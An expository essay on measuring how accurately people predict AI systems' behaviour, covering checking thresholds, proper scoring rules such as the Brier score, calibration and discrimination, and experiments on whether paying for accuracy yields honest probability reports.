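# Measuring how accurately people predict what AI systems will do

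## What is being measured, and how a belief is scored

People who use an AI system form expectations about which questions it will get right, what it will recommend, and whether it will flatter them or tell them the truth. Psychologists call the working idea a person uses to predict new cases a mental model. To measure how accurate these expectations are, researchers ask people for numerical predictions of what a system will do, then run the system and compare. They borrowed the scoring from weather forecasting and the practice of paying people for accurate answers from experimental economics. Most of the experiments so far used older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their results describe those models and what people thought of them at the time.

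### When checking pays

Take a supervisor who receives a brief that an AI system has drafted. She can check it or send it on. A check takes ten minutes (call this C). If she sends the brief on and it contains an error, someone will later spend 500 minutes clearing up the mess (call this L). She thinks the brief contains an error with probability p. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a check catches any error and that fixing it takes no time. Checking then costs C for certain, and not checking costs p × L on average. She should check when

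p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

With these numbers the threshold is 10/500, or 2%.

Meteorologists have long used this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, applies it to someone deciding whether to prepare for bad weather, and traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The only thing the rule requires us to know about the decision-maker is the ratio C/L. Two supervisors with the same belief about the same system can therefore both be right to act quite differently if their ratios differ.

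Now suppose the system makes an error in 10% of its briefs. A supervisor who puts the figure at 5% is off by half, but she still checks and so loses nothing. One who puts it at 1% stops checking and loses an average of 50 minutes per brief, when a check would have taken ten. The size of the mistake matters less than whether it puts her estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for checking. An *oversight-relevant belief* is a belief about an AI system that changes whether a person checks, delegates to, corrects or stops it. Beliefs about how often the system invents figures usually qualify, while beliefs about how many parameters it has usually don't.

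Real checks are slower and less certain than this. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average. A missed error takes up c minutes later, and a found one takes R minutes to repair. The first minute of looking has roughly a p/κ chance of finding an error, which would save c − R minutes, so starting to look is worthwhile when p > κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%.

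The model also expresses the harm from a false belief in minutes. Suppose a worker thinks the system errs one-tenth as often as it does, but still does some checking. The worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the harm from the extra errors is counted. A worker who thinks the system errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on an assumption about how quickly searching turns up errors, but Lijo proves that, under any such assumption, overestimating the system never slows the work or reduces the number of missed errors.

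Lijo then tested the idea on AI reviewers checking AI drafts. When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used one language model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of what a human supervisor would do, but it shows how much damage a false error rate can do when nothing else about the task changes.

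Lijo calculates that a supervisor would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error before she could say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate was below the 0.85% threshold. Hardly anyone will do that, so most people will rely on their impressions.

### Belief, trust, liking and reliance

Measuring accuracy requires predictions that can turn out to be false, such as "It will get this wrong with probability 10%", which can be tested over enough cases. A questionnaire about trust doesn't provide this, because no outcome could show a score of five out of seven to be false. Liking a system is even less related to predicting what it will do, since a person may enjoy a chatbot's manner and still expect it to get the arithmetic wrong.

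*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on people who make decisions with AI advice, and treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behavior. The two can differ, since someone may trust a system highly without ever having assessed its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Good decisions depend on appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Fairly few studies measure this directly. Out of 729 search results, the review kept 22 that did so with objective measures, and 20 of those used novices.

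In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said of AI, "It's terrible at math", and also, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The paper correctly treats this as a dissociation between trust and reliance, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the checking rule, a person who uses an answer unchecked may think errors are unlikely, find checking too much trouble, or not much mind being wrong, and we can't tell which from their behavior alone.

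Trust scales have some use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a three-item scale by McGrath and colleagues. Scores on the scale changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review adds that a high or low score alone can't establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust follows the evidence and whether the person's actions fit the risk.

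When people are asked for a probability, they may not act on the number they give. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two conditions for treating a stated probability as a real belief. The probability should reflect everything the agent knows that bears on the decision, and the agent's actions should change when the probability changes. They tested language models on medical diagnosis and found that the models' actions reflected some information that their stated probabilities left out, though not much for the strongest models.

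The two conditions apply to people as well as machines. A supervisor who said "5%" about every brief but mostly checked the ones that turned out to be wrong would know more than she reported, and scoring only her numbers would underrate her. With people, asking about a belief can also change it. Yamin and colleagues note that researchers often judge a method of *belief elicitation* (asking for a probability or an estimate in a way meant to reveal what someone really thinks) by how well the answers predict what people later do.

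### What people are asked to predict

The experiments differ a good deal in what they ask about, and the target affects what a wrong prediction means.

| Target | A typical question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a task | Will the model solve this algebra problem? | An answer key, applied to the model's output |
| A choice without a right answer | Which of these two gambles would the model pick for me? | The model's own choices |
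| A trait or a kind of misconduct | How often will it agree with a user who is wrong? | A count of cases, under a stated definition |
| Correctness of an answer already shown | Is this answer right? | An answer key, applied to an output that no longer changes |

To predict whether a system will succeed at a task, a person needs some idea of its *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Knowing the subject helps less than one might think, because a mathematician can solve a problem and still have no idea whether the model can.

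When the person predicting can see the system's answer, expertise helps a great deal, because she can work the problem herself. A good score may then reflect only her skill at algebra, not her understanding of the system. Still, this is the closest of the four to a supervisor reviewing a draft.

Some choices, such as between a safer and a riskier gamble, have no right answer, so a prediction can be scored only against what the model chose. A person who thinks the riskier gamble is better may still correctly predict that the model will pick the safer one. The experimenter has to keep "what will it choose?" separate from "what should it choose?", because participants may confuse the two.

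Traits and misconduct need a definition before anyone can count them. For example, a model might soften a criticism but still make it, and people may disagree about whether that is flattery. Two people who expect the same behavior may then give different estimates of how often the model flatters because they define flattery differently. Some of the behavior that overseers worry about most is also rare, which makes it hard to predict and makes the predictions hard to score.

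### Scoring rules

Suppose someone says a model has a 30% chance of making an error, and it makes one. It would be harsh to call her wrong, since she said this could happen. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a score or a payment. She can then be judged by her average score over many predictions.

Many scoring formulas that look sensible reward dishonesty. The linear score, for example, gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happened. If she believes an error has a 70% chance and reports a probability of q, her expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists the linear score among commonly used rules that don't encourage honest reports.

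A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected score is best when the stated probability equals the person's true belief. If any other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The oldest example comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, studying the scoring scheme when they should have been studying the weather. His remedy, now called the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

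Brier score = (q − y)².

Lower is better. A report of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones.)

The proof that the rule is proper takes a few lines. Let p be what the person believes and q what she reports. She expects the event with probability p, in which case she scores (1 − q)², and expects it not to happen with probability 1 − p, in which case she scores q². Her expected score is

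p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on her report. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting honestly, and misreporting raises her expected penalty by exactly (q − p)².

Reporting a number close to one's true belief lowers the average score only slightly. Someone who believes 10% but reports 5% loses 0.0025 points on average, or a quarter of a cent if a point is worth a dollar. Reporting 1% instead loses less than a cent, even though 10% and 1% lie on opposite sides of the supervisor's 2% threshold. The proof also assumes that people care only about their average score, which may not be true of people who dislike risk. Some experimenters therefore use a binarized scoring rule, where accuracy raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Whether any such payment makes people honest in practice is a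 separate question.

The main alternative is the logarithmic rule, which dates from work by Good in 1952. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened, so it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so this rule is strictly proper too. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give both rules as standard examples and mention that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. They also warn that some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which matters when comparing papers.

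The two rules differ mostly in how they score probabilities near 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, reporting 1% when you believe 10% adds as much to your expected penalty as reporting 41% when you believe 50%, since both reports are off by nine percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the first misreport adds almost nine times as much as the second, and someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this makes a false claim of impossibility "an unforgivable sin", in a passage quoted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). In oversight, the error does seem fairly serious, because a supervisor who is certain that a system will never cheat will never check for cheating. But experimenters cannot make participants pay an infinite penalty.

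Dimitriadis and colleagues also connect scoring to the checking rule, whose threshold is θ = C/L. Relative to perfect foresight, a supervisor loses C when she checks a sound brief and L − C when she passes a faulty one, so the two losses are in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. Scaling these losses to 2θ and 2(1 − θ) and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. If there was an error, she incurs a loss at every threshold above her stated q, and the average is (1 − q)². If there was none, she incurs a loss at every threshold below q, and the average is q². A Brier score is therefore the average loss of a population of decision-makers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

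Supervisors' thresholds for checking an AI system are probably not spread evenly. When errors are serious and checks take little effort, the thresholds cluster near zero. The Brier score gives that region little weight, since thresholds below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range, so a good Brier score is less reassuring in these cases than it seems.

Yes-or-no predictions are worse because they test a belief against only one threshold, usually one half. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses several standard formulas to combine two sources' probabilities for the same claim, 0.3 and 0.8. The results range from 0.55 to 0.86, but four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 would need to know which formula was right, because the choice could change the decision.

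### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score doesn't distinguish between two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if someone is well calibrated, 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

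A person can have one without the other. Suppose a model answers ten hard questions and gets five wrong. Anna and Ben each state the probability that the model will get each question wrong. Anna knows only the overall error rate, so she says 50% every time. Ben has some sense of which questions are hard for the model. He says 95% for five questions, and the model gets four of them wrong. He says 5% for the other five, and the model gets one wrong.

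Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she gives every question the same probability, 50%. Ben is overconfident, since his 95% forecasts should have been 80% and his 5% forecasts should have been 20%, but he has some ability to tell which outcomes are more likely. Anna scores 0.25 on every question. Ben scores 0.0025 on eight questions and 0.9025 on the two he got wrong, so his average is 0.1825, which is better than Anna's because lower scores are better.

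The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score into three parts. Group the predictions by the probability stated. Let P be that probability, f the frequency of errors within the group, and b the frequency of errors overall. Then, averaging over all the predictions,

- reliability is the average of (P − f)²,
- resolution is the average of (f − b)²,
- uncertainty is b(1 − b),

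and the Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty. The names are a little unfortunate, because a *low* reliability term is good: it measures miscalibration. Resolution measures discrimination, and more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is what a person would score by stating the overall frequency every time.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
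|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to see where the parts come from. Replacing each of Ben's numbers with the frequency it should have matched, 80% or 20%, improves his score to 0.16. The improvement of 0.0225 is his reliability term, which measures his overconfidence. The gap between 0.16 and Anna's 0.25 is his resolution, which measures how much his knowledge improves the score.

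Whether Ben's better score makes him the better supervisor depends on the threshold for checking. Suppose each missed error loses 100 minutes. If a check takes 30 minutes, Anna checks all ten answers and spends 300 minutes, while Ben checks five and misses one error, for a total of 250. If a check takes 10 minutes, Anna spends 100 minutes and Ben loses 150, because his 5% estimate led him to skip checks that were worth making. If Ben had said 80% and 20%, he would have done at least as well as Anna in both cases. Overconfidence can do little harm on average and still lose a lot of time for the people who have the most reason to check.

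Overconfidence in one situation can outweigh accurate forecasts in others. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes a hypothetical forecaster who faces six equally common situations, gives the exact probability in five of them, and in the sixth says 100% when the true probability is 55%. That error brings the reliability term to about 0.034, which exceeds the resolution term of about 0.029, so the forecaster would have scored better by giving the overall average every time.

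Experiments often ask people how many answers the model will get wrong, but this question can't separate Anna from Ben, since both would correctly say five out of ten. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score in another way, into three terms. One is the squared difference between the average forecast and the actual frequency, which is zero for both Anna and Ben. They differ only in the other two terms, which concern how much the forecasts vary and how closely they track the outcomes. An experiment that asks only for an overall accuracy figure tests whether people are right on average, but it can't show whether they know *which* answers to check.

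Ten predictions can illustrate the method, but a real measurement needs far more. If a person never states the same probability twice, each group holds one prediction, the observed frequency in it is 0 or 1, and resolution comes out as perfect however bad the predictions are. Researchers therefore pool nearby probabilities into bins, but the result then depends on how the bins are chosen. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice with a method that forms the groups automatically, requiring only that observed frequencies never fall as stated probabilities rise.

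### One output or many

In the cases so far, the model either erred or it didn't. The outcome is less clear-cut with language models, because the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) at zero, the commercial services don't answer identically every time.

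A model's score can vary widely between runs of the same test. *When Elo Lies* (2026) describes models taking the same eight programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third, because it solved different problems each time. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948, so some models are much steadier than others. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated its tests 30 times and found that the best model beat its closest rival in only 88% of head-to-head runs.

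Suppose a model gets a certain question right 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 99%. The first forecaster is exactly right, but if the experimenter records only one answer, there is a 70% chance that it is correct and the second forecaster gets the better score. The Brier rule is still proper here, so the first forecaster will tend to score better over enough questions. On any one question, though, chance can affect the score more than knowledge does. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

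Most of this can be fixed by making the target the fraction of correct answers over n independent runs. By the same algebra as before, the expected squared error of a report q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, and with 100 runs the part of the error due to luck shrinks from 0.21 to 0.0021. Doing that many runs is practical. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests language models on data science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times and finds patterns of instability that do not show up at all in a single run.

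The experimenter also has to define success over many runs. *GardenBench* (2026) cites work by Mehta in which an agent's performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to be consistent over eight. If every run of every task had carried a 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. So it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, which gives people a pattern to learn when predicting it.

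Repetition helps only if the system stays the same between runs, and a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers a series of different models. *GardenBench* gives the same model the same prompts every day, partly to detect such changes, and a full round of tests costs under $50. The best target is a frequency over repeated runs of a dated version, with the prompt and settings recorded. The exception is when someone is judging an answer already on the screen, because the target is then that single output, which won't change.

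## Does paying for accuracy produce honest reports?

When experimenters pay people according to their Brier scores, a cautious person may have a reason to report something other than what she believes. Economists call a payment scheme *incentive-compatible* if an honest report is the person's best choice. After 2013, many adopted the binarized scoring rule, which in theory is incentive-compatible for cautious people too. But in the best-known test of the rule, people reported less honestly when they knew how it determined their pay.

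### Why cautious people report closer to 50%

Suppose an experimenter pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, and Carla believes a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If she reports 70%, she gets $91 if the model is right and $51 if it is wrong, which averages $79. If she reports 50%, she gets $75 either way. The honest report earns $4 more on average, but its payment is uncertain, so someone who dislikes risk may report 50% instead.

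She will usually stop short of 50%. Let u(w) be the value she places on w dollars, and let w₁ and w₀ be her payments if the model is right and if it is wrong. Setting the slope of her expected value to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(w₁)/u′(w₀).

A cautious person values an extra dollar less when she already has more. For any report above 50%, w₁ is larger than w₀, so the last fraction is below one and her best report is lower than her belief. Her best report is still above 50%, because the two payments are equal at 50% and she gains by moving up a little from there. For example, if Carla values money in proportion to its square root, she reports about 65%.

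An experimenter who sees Carla's 65% can't tell whether she is unsure about the model or cautious with money. The economist Healy lists three remedies in *ExpEcon Methods*, his teaching slides from 2026. Two come from the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested in 1971 keeping payments small enough that risk hardly matters, or paying people in chances of winning a prize. The third is to measure each person's attitude to risk and correct their reports for it.

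### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the idea of paying in chances into a simple procedure:

1. The participant states a probability.
2. The experimenter sees whether the event happened and works out the Brier score.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The participant wins a fixed prize if her Brier score is below that number. Otherwise she gets nothing, or a smaller prize.

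Her chance of winning is therefore one minus her Brier score. If Carla reports 70%, she wins with probability 0.91 if the model is right and 0.51 if it is wrong, so overall her chance is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she reports 50%, her chance is 0.75. In general it is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q = p. These are the same numbers as in the dollar version, but now there is no safe middle payment for her to prefer. She either wins the prize or doesn't, and however much she dislikes risk, a 79% chance of a prize is better than a 75% chance.

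The rule still depends on some assumptions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the prize has to be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Someone who expects to lose work if the model does well might want the money more in that case, and would then overstate the chance that it does well. She also has to combine the two chances of winning, 0.91 and 0.51, into one overall chance, and Healy notes that people have often failed to do this in other kinds of experiment.

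Hossain and Okui's participants reported more accurately under the new rule than under plain Brier payments. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each participant saw only one of the two rules. But an improvement over Brier payments doesn't show that people reported honestly under the new rule.

### The test with known probabilities

To check whether a report is honest, one has to know what the person believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore told participants the probability they would be asked to report. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and students in Pittsburgh were told the chance that it would choose red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then used a slider to report the probability that the urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake. Anyone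 who understood the task and wanted the prize should have repeated the number on the screen, so the experimenters counted any other answer as a false report.

Each group had about 60 people, and each person completed ten rounds. Every group in the table was paid under the binarized rule and was told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned.

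| Group | What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A description of the rule, the chances of winning for any answer they considered, and feedback | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool for working out the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description | A short description of the rule, without the chances of winning | 24.5% | 27.8% |
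| No Information | Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The people who knew most about the incentives gave about twice as many false reports as those who knew least. In the Information group, 85% of participants gave at least one false report, and the average false report was off by about 17 percentage points.

Most of the extra false reports in the Information group, compared with the No Information group, moved toward 50%, which the rule was supposed to prevent. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of the Information group's reports moved toward 50% and 17% toward the nearer extreme, compared with 6% and 11% in the No Information group.

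Another group started with no details about the payments, but after each round they saw what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. People seem to have learned to misreport as they learned how the payments worked.

The payments help explain why people shift their reports toward the center. Suppose the chance of red is 80% and someone reports 70%. Her chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This looks like a good trade, but it lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%. One participant explained that by answering 50% "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". Dislike of risk doesn't explain the pattern, because the experimenters measured it separately and it didn't predict who misreported. Difficulty combining the chances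 is part of the explanation, since the calculator removed the pull toward the center. However, the group with the calculator still gave many false reports.

The temptation is greatest for beliefs near 0% or 100%. A supervisor might believe that a system errs in 1% of its briefs but report 11%. If a brief contains an error, the false report raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21%. If it doesn't, her chance falls from 99.99% to 98.79%. Given her actual belief, misreporting lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point. But if her threshold for checking is 2%, her report is above it while her belief is below it, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that she should check. Danz and colleagues didn't test probabilities this extreme, but they estimated that reports moved about 29% of the way to the center when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and only 15% when it was 30% or 70%.

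In a further test, the researchers did not ask about beliefs. They told 162 people how likely a red ticket was, showed them the pairs of chances of winning that the rule offers, such as 96% if a red ticket counts and 36% if a blue one does, and let them choose a pair. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance, half chose a pair closer to the center than the best one, and a fifth chose a more extreme one.

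Danz and colleagues conclude that a scheme can be incentive-compatible in theory but not in behavior. It is incentive-compatible in theory if honesty is best for a person with the preferences that the proof assumes. For behavioral incentive compatibility, they propose two minimum conditions: telling people about the incentives should make them more honest, and most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule failed both. These conditions seem fair, since a payment is meant to give people a reason to be honest, and one that works only while people don't understand it doesn't do that.

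False reports can also change what a study finds. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students, and asked them how likely they were to win a tournament. Among students who weren't shown the chances of winning the prize for accuracy, men rated their probability of winning the tournament 15 points higher than women who performed similarly. Among students who were shown those chances, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved toward the center. A study comparing engineers' and nurses' predictions of an AI system could miss a real difference in the same way.

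All the groups in the table had the same payment rule, so the experiment shows that *explaining* the incentives made reports worse. It didn't test whether reports would have been better without payment.

### Attempts to replicate the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull toward the center. This makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way.

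A study registered at the technical university in Freiberg, Germany, could have done that. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 people at a conference for five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds are known exactly, and to show only half of them the payment details. Only eight people took part, too few to settle much. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, marks the study as completed but lists no data or paper.

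The most serious challenge comes from Healy, who describes two experiments with different results. In the first, with John Kagel, students at Ohio State answered questions alone and also in pairs who had to agree on a number over a chat window, which let the experimenters read the chats for signs of deliberate misreporting. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 97% of those working alone under the binarized rule correctly said 60%, compared with 92% of those who saw no details. On a question where the right answer was 50%, 85% of the binarized group answered correctly, compared with 94% of the other group. Some pairs experimented with the payment calculator, but mostly on questions where they had no idea of the answer, and only two pairs under the binarized rule knowingly reported something other than what they thought.

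Healy then ran an online version with about 500 American adults and again did not reproduce the Pittsburgh result. In a preliminary test, he paid people by the linear score, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%. Few people exaggerated their reports to earn more, and Healy writes that he "can't get people to lie."

Healy suggests that the Pittsburgh slider may have been hard to set exactly, and that the chances of winning, which changed on the screen as people moved it, may have been distracting. Difficulty setting the slider can't explain much. Even ignoring errors of up to five points, Danz and colleagues found that 41% of the Information group's reports were false when the true chance wasn't 50%, and the No Information group used the same slider. Distraction is more plausible. Healy's marble question also left little room for a pull toward the center, because its answer was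 60%. I think the two sets of results suggest that the display matters a great deal. Healy advises explaining the payment in the instructions and keeping it off the screen where people answer.

### What other payments reward

If seeing the numbers leads people to report falsely, an experimenter can leave them out. Participants are then told, truthfully, that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning, and the binarized rule is applied without being explained. This gave the fewest false reports in Pittsburgh, but people have to take the claim on trust. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about it, since the incentives are supposed to make people report truthfully. Participants didn't seem to mind, and only one of the 60 asked to see the details afterwards. In Healy's experiment with Kagel, though, the group without details did worst on the hard questions, so the details may sometimes help people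 concentrate.

Other schemes are easier to explain but reward a different answer. Suppose someone has to predict a model's score on a test of 100 questions. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it will score 90, a 25% chance of 60 and a 35% chance of 30. Her best answer depends on the payment scheme.

| Payment | Her best answer | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| A chance of a prize that falls with the squared error | 61.5 | The mean |
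| Choices between a prize if the score is at least m and a coin toss for the same prize | 60 | The median |
| A prize if the guess is exactly right | 90 | The mode, or likeliest value |
| A prize if the guess is within 15 points | 75 | The center of the likeliest 30-point range |

She thinks a score of 75 is impossible, but answering 75 gives her a 65% chance of winning the last payment, because that answer wins if the score is either 60 or 90. Each of the four answers is honest in the sense that it follows from her real beliefs and the payment. But a researcher who mistakes one kind of answer for another can misjudge her beliefs. Suppose they are exactly right, so that models like this one score 61.5 on average. A researcher who paid for exact guesses and compared her 90 with that average would conclude that she overestimated the model by 28.5 points.

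The advantage of window payments is that anyone can understand them and a bad guess loses the whole prize. But if the window is wide enough to cover everything a forecaster thinks possible, she can shift her guess without expecting to lose anything. If it is narrow, she may win so rarely that she stops trying.

Paying for an exact frequency works in a similar way. Suppose people win a prize for correctly guessing how many of ten questions a model will get right. Someone who thinks each question has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, should say seven whenever p is between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 64% to 73%. Her answer is easy to interpret but not very precise. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends asking for the probability that one randomly chosen case succeeds, which is simpler because it is a single number, while a belief about a frequency is a distribution.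 Researchers can't work out the answer to one question from the answer to the other, since people's beliefs about frequencies don't follow from their beliefs about single cases as probability theory requires.

Another family of schemes replaces the formula with a series of choices. In each row of a list, the person picks either "$8 if the model is right" or "$8 with a 1% chance", then the same bet or a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. One row, chosen at random, determines the payment. Someone who thinks the model has a 70% chance of being right should take the bet until the list reaches 70% and then switch. The switching point reveals her probability, and she never needs to combine chances across the two outcomes, because she only picks the option she prefers in each row. The weakness is that mistakes reduce the chance of winning even less than under the binarized rule. With a belief of 70%,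 switching at 70% wins about 74.5% of the time and switching at 50% wins about 72.5%, a difference of two percentage points instead of four.

In the clock version, the alternative chance climbs slowly on a screen, and the person stops it when she would rather have that chance than the bet. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares this with asking people to state the number, and finds the clock more accurate when enough of the participants are naive about the scheme. People are more likely to follow their best strategy when they face one decision at a time. The clock may also stop at random before a person has acted, which removes some of the naive answers, but in those cases the experimenter learns only that the person hadn't stopped it yet.

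### Is it worth paying at all?

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they think and pay everyone the same. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tried this with 470 people on Amazon's online labor market. One group was paid a flat fee, another was paid under the binarized rule, and the third was paid under a version of the choice between a bet and a known chance. On questions with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, the three groups were equally accurate on average. The flat-fee group also took the least time.

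*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists and a colleague, found that both payment schemes produced larger errors than unpaid questions, and that the binarized rule produced the largest. According to a summary on 190researchblog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under the other scheme, but not under the binarized rule. This suggests that difficulty with the arithmetic isn't the only problem with the rule.

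Still, dice are an easy test for an unpaid question, because there is little to think about and nobody has a reason to lie. Burdea and Woon also asked people how sure they were of their answers to a quiz and how well others had done. On these questions, people paid a flat fee answered exactly 50% most often, and people paid under the binarized rule did so least often. An answer of 50% can mean that someone thought hard and is still unsure, or that they made little effort. If money makes people think, it is most useful for questions that many people have never formed an estimate about, such as how often an AI system will invent a source.

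The wider evidence is mixed. Another set of Healy's slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, lists studies in which payment brought estimates closer to the truth or reduced noise, and others in which it made no difference or did harm. Findings also differ on who benefits. Burdea and Woon found that payment improved accuracy only among less educated people, while Healy cites work by Burfurd and Wilkening in which it helped those who already had a basic grasp of probability. Burdea and Woon also say that in earlier laboratory studies, paid beliefs were no more accurate than unpaid ones but better predicted what people went on to do. That is a good reason to pay in oversight research, because researchers ask a supervisor for her error estimate to learn whether she will check.

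Paying for accuracy can also counter other motives for misreporting. Healy's example is a salesperson who wants to seem more confident than he is. Many people have a similar stake in AI, since they may sell it, fear it or have told their friends that it is useless, and with a flat fee they lose no money by exaggerating. But the prize has to be large enough to matter. Under the binarized rule, a ten-point exaggeration reduces the chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, an expected loss of eight cents.

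Paying participants to predict their own work accurately may change the work. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies when this can be avoided. Suppose someone answers a multiple-choice question with an AI system's help and wins a prize if she is right. She can then win a second prize, under the binarized rule, for predicting whether she was right. If she is 50% sure of her best answer, she has a 50% chance of the first prize and a 75% chance of the second. If she instead picks an option she knows is wrong and reports a 0% chance of being right, she loses the first prize but is certain to win the second. When the second prize is more than twice the first, she earns more on average by answering wrong on purpose. Asking her to predict an AI's answer that she can't influence avoids the problem.

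Many questions about oversight don't require a full probability. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above the cutoff that matters for the decision. If the threshold for checking a brief is 2%, the experimenter could offer a choice between $8 if the brief contains an error and a 2% chance of $8. Someone who thinks an error is 10% likely should choose the first option, and choosing the second would cost her 64 cents on average. Under the binarized rule with the same prize, reporting 1% instead of 10% would cost her only about six cents on average.

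Risk-averse people have no reason to misreport here, because there is only one prize. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a related case where an agent receives a reward of 1 for being on the right side of a 50% threshold, and can first buy information that raises her chance of being right from one half to three quarters. The information is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral agent and about 0.26 to one type of risk-averse agent, so risk aversion doesn't necessarily discourage people from researching the question. But a single choice shows only which side of the threshold someone's estimate is on, so a researcher who wants to measure calibration still has to ask for a probability.

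## Predicting which mathematics questions ChatGPT gets right

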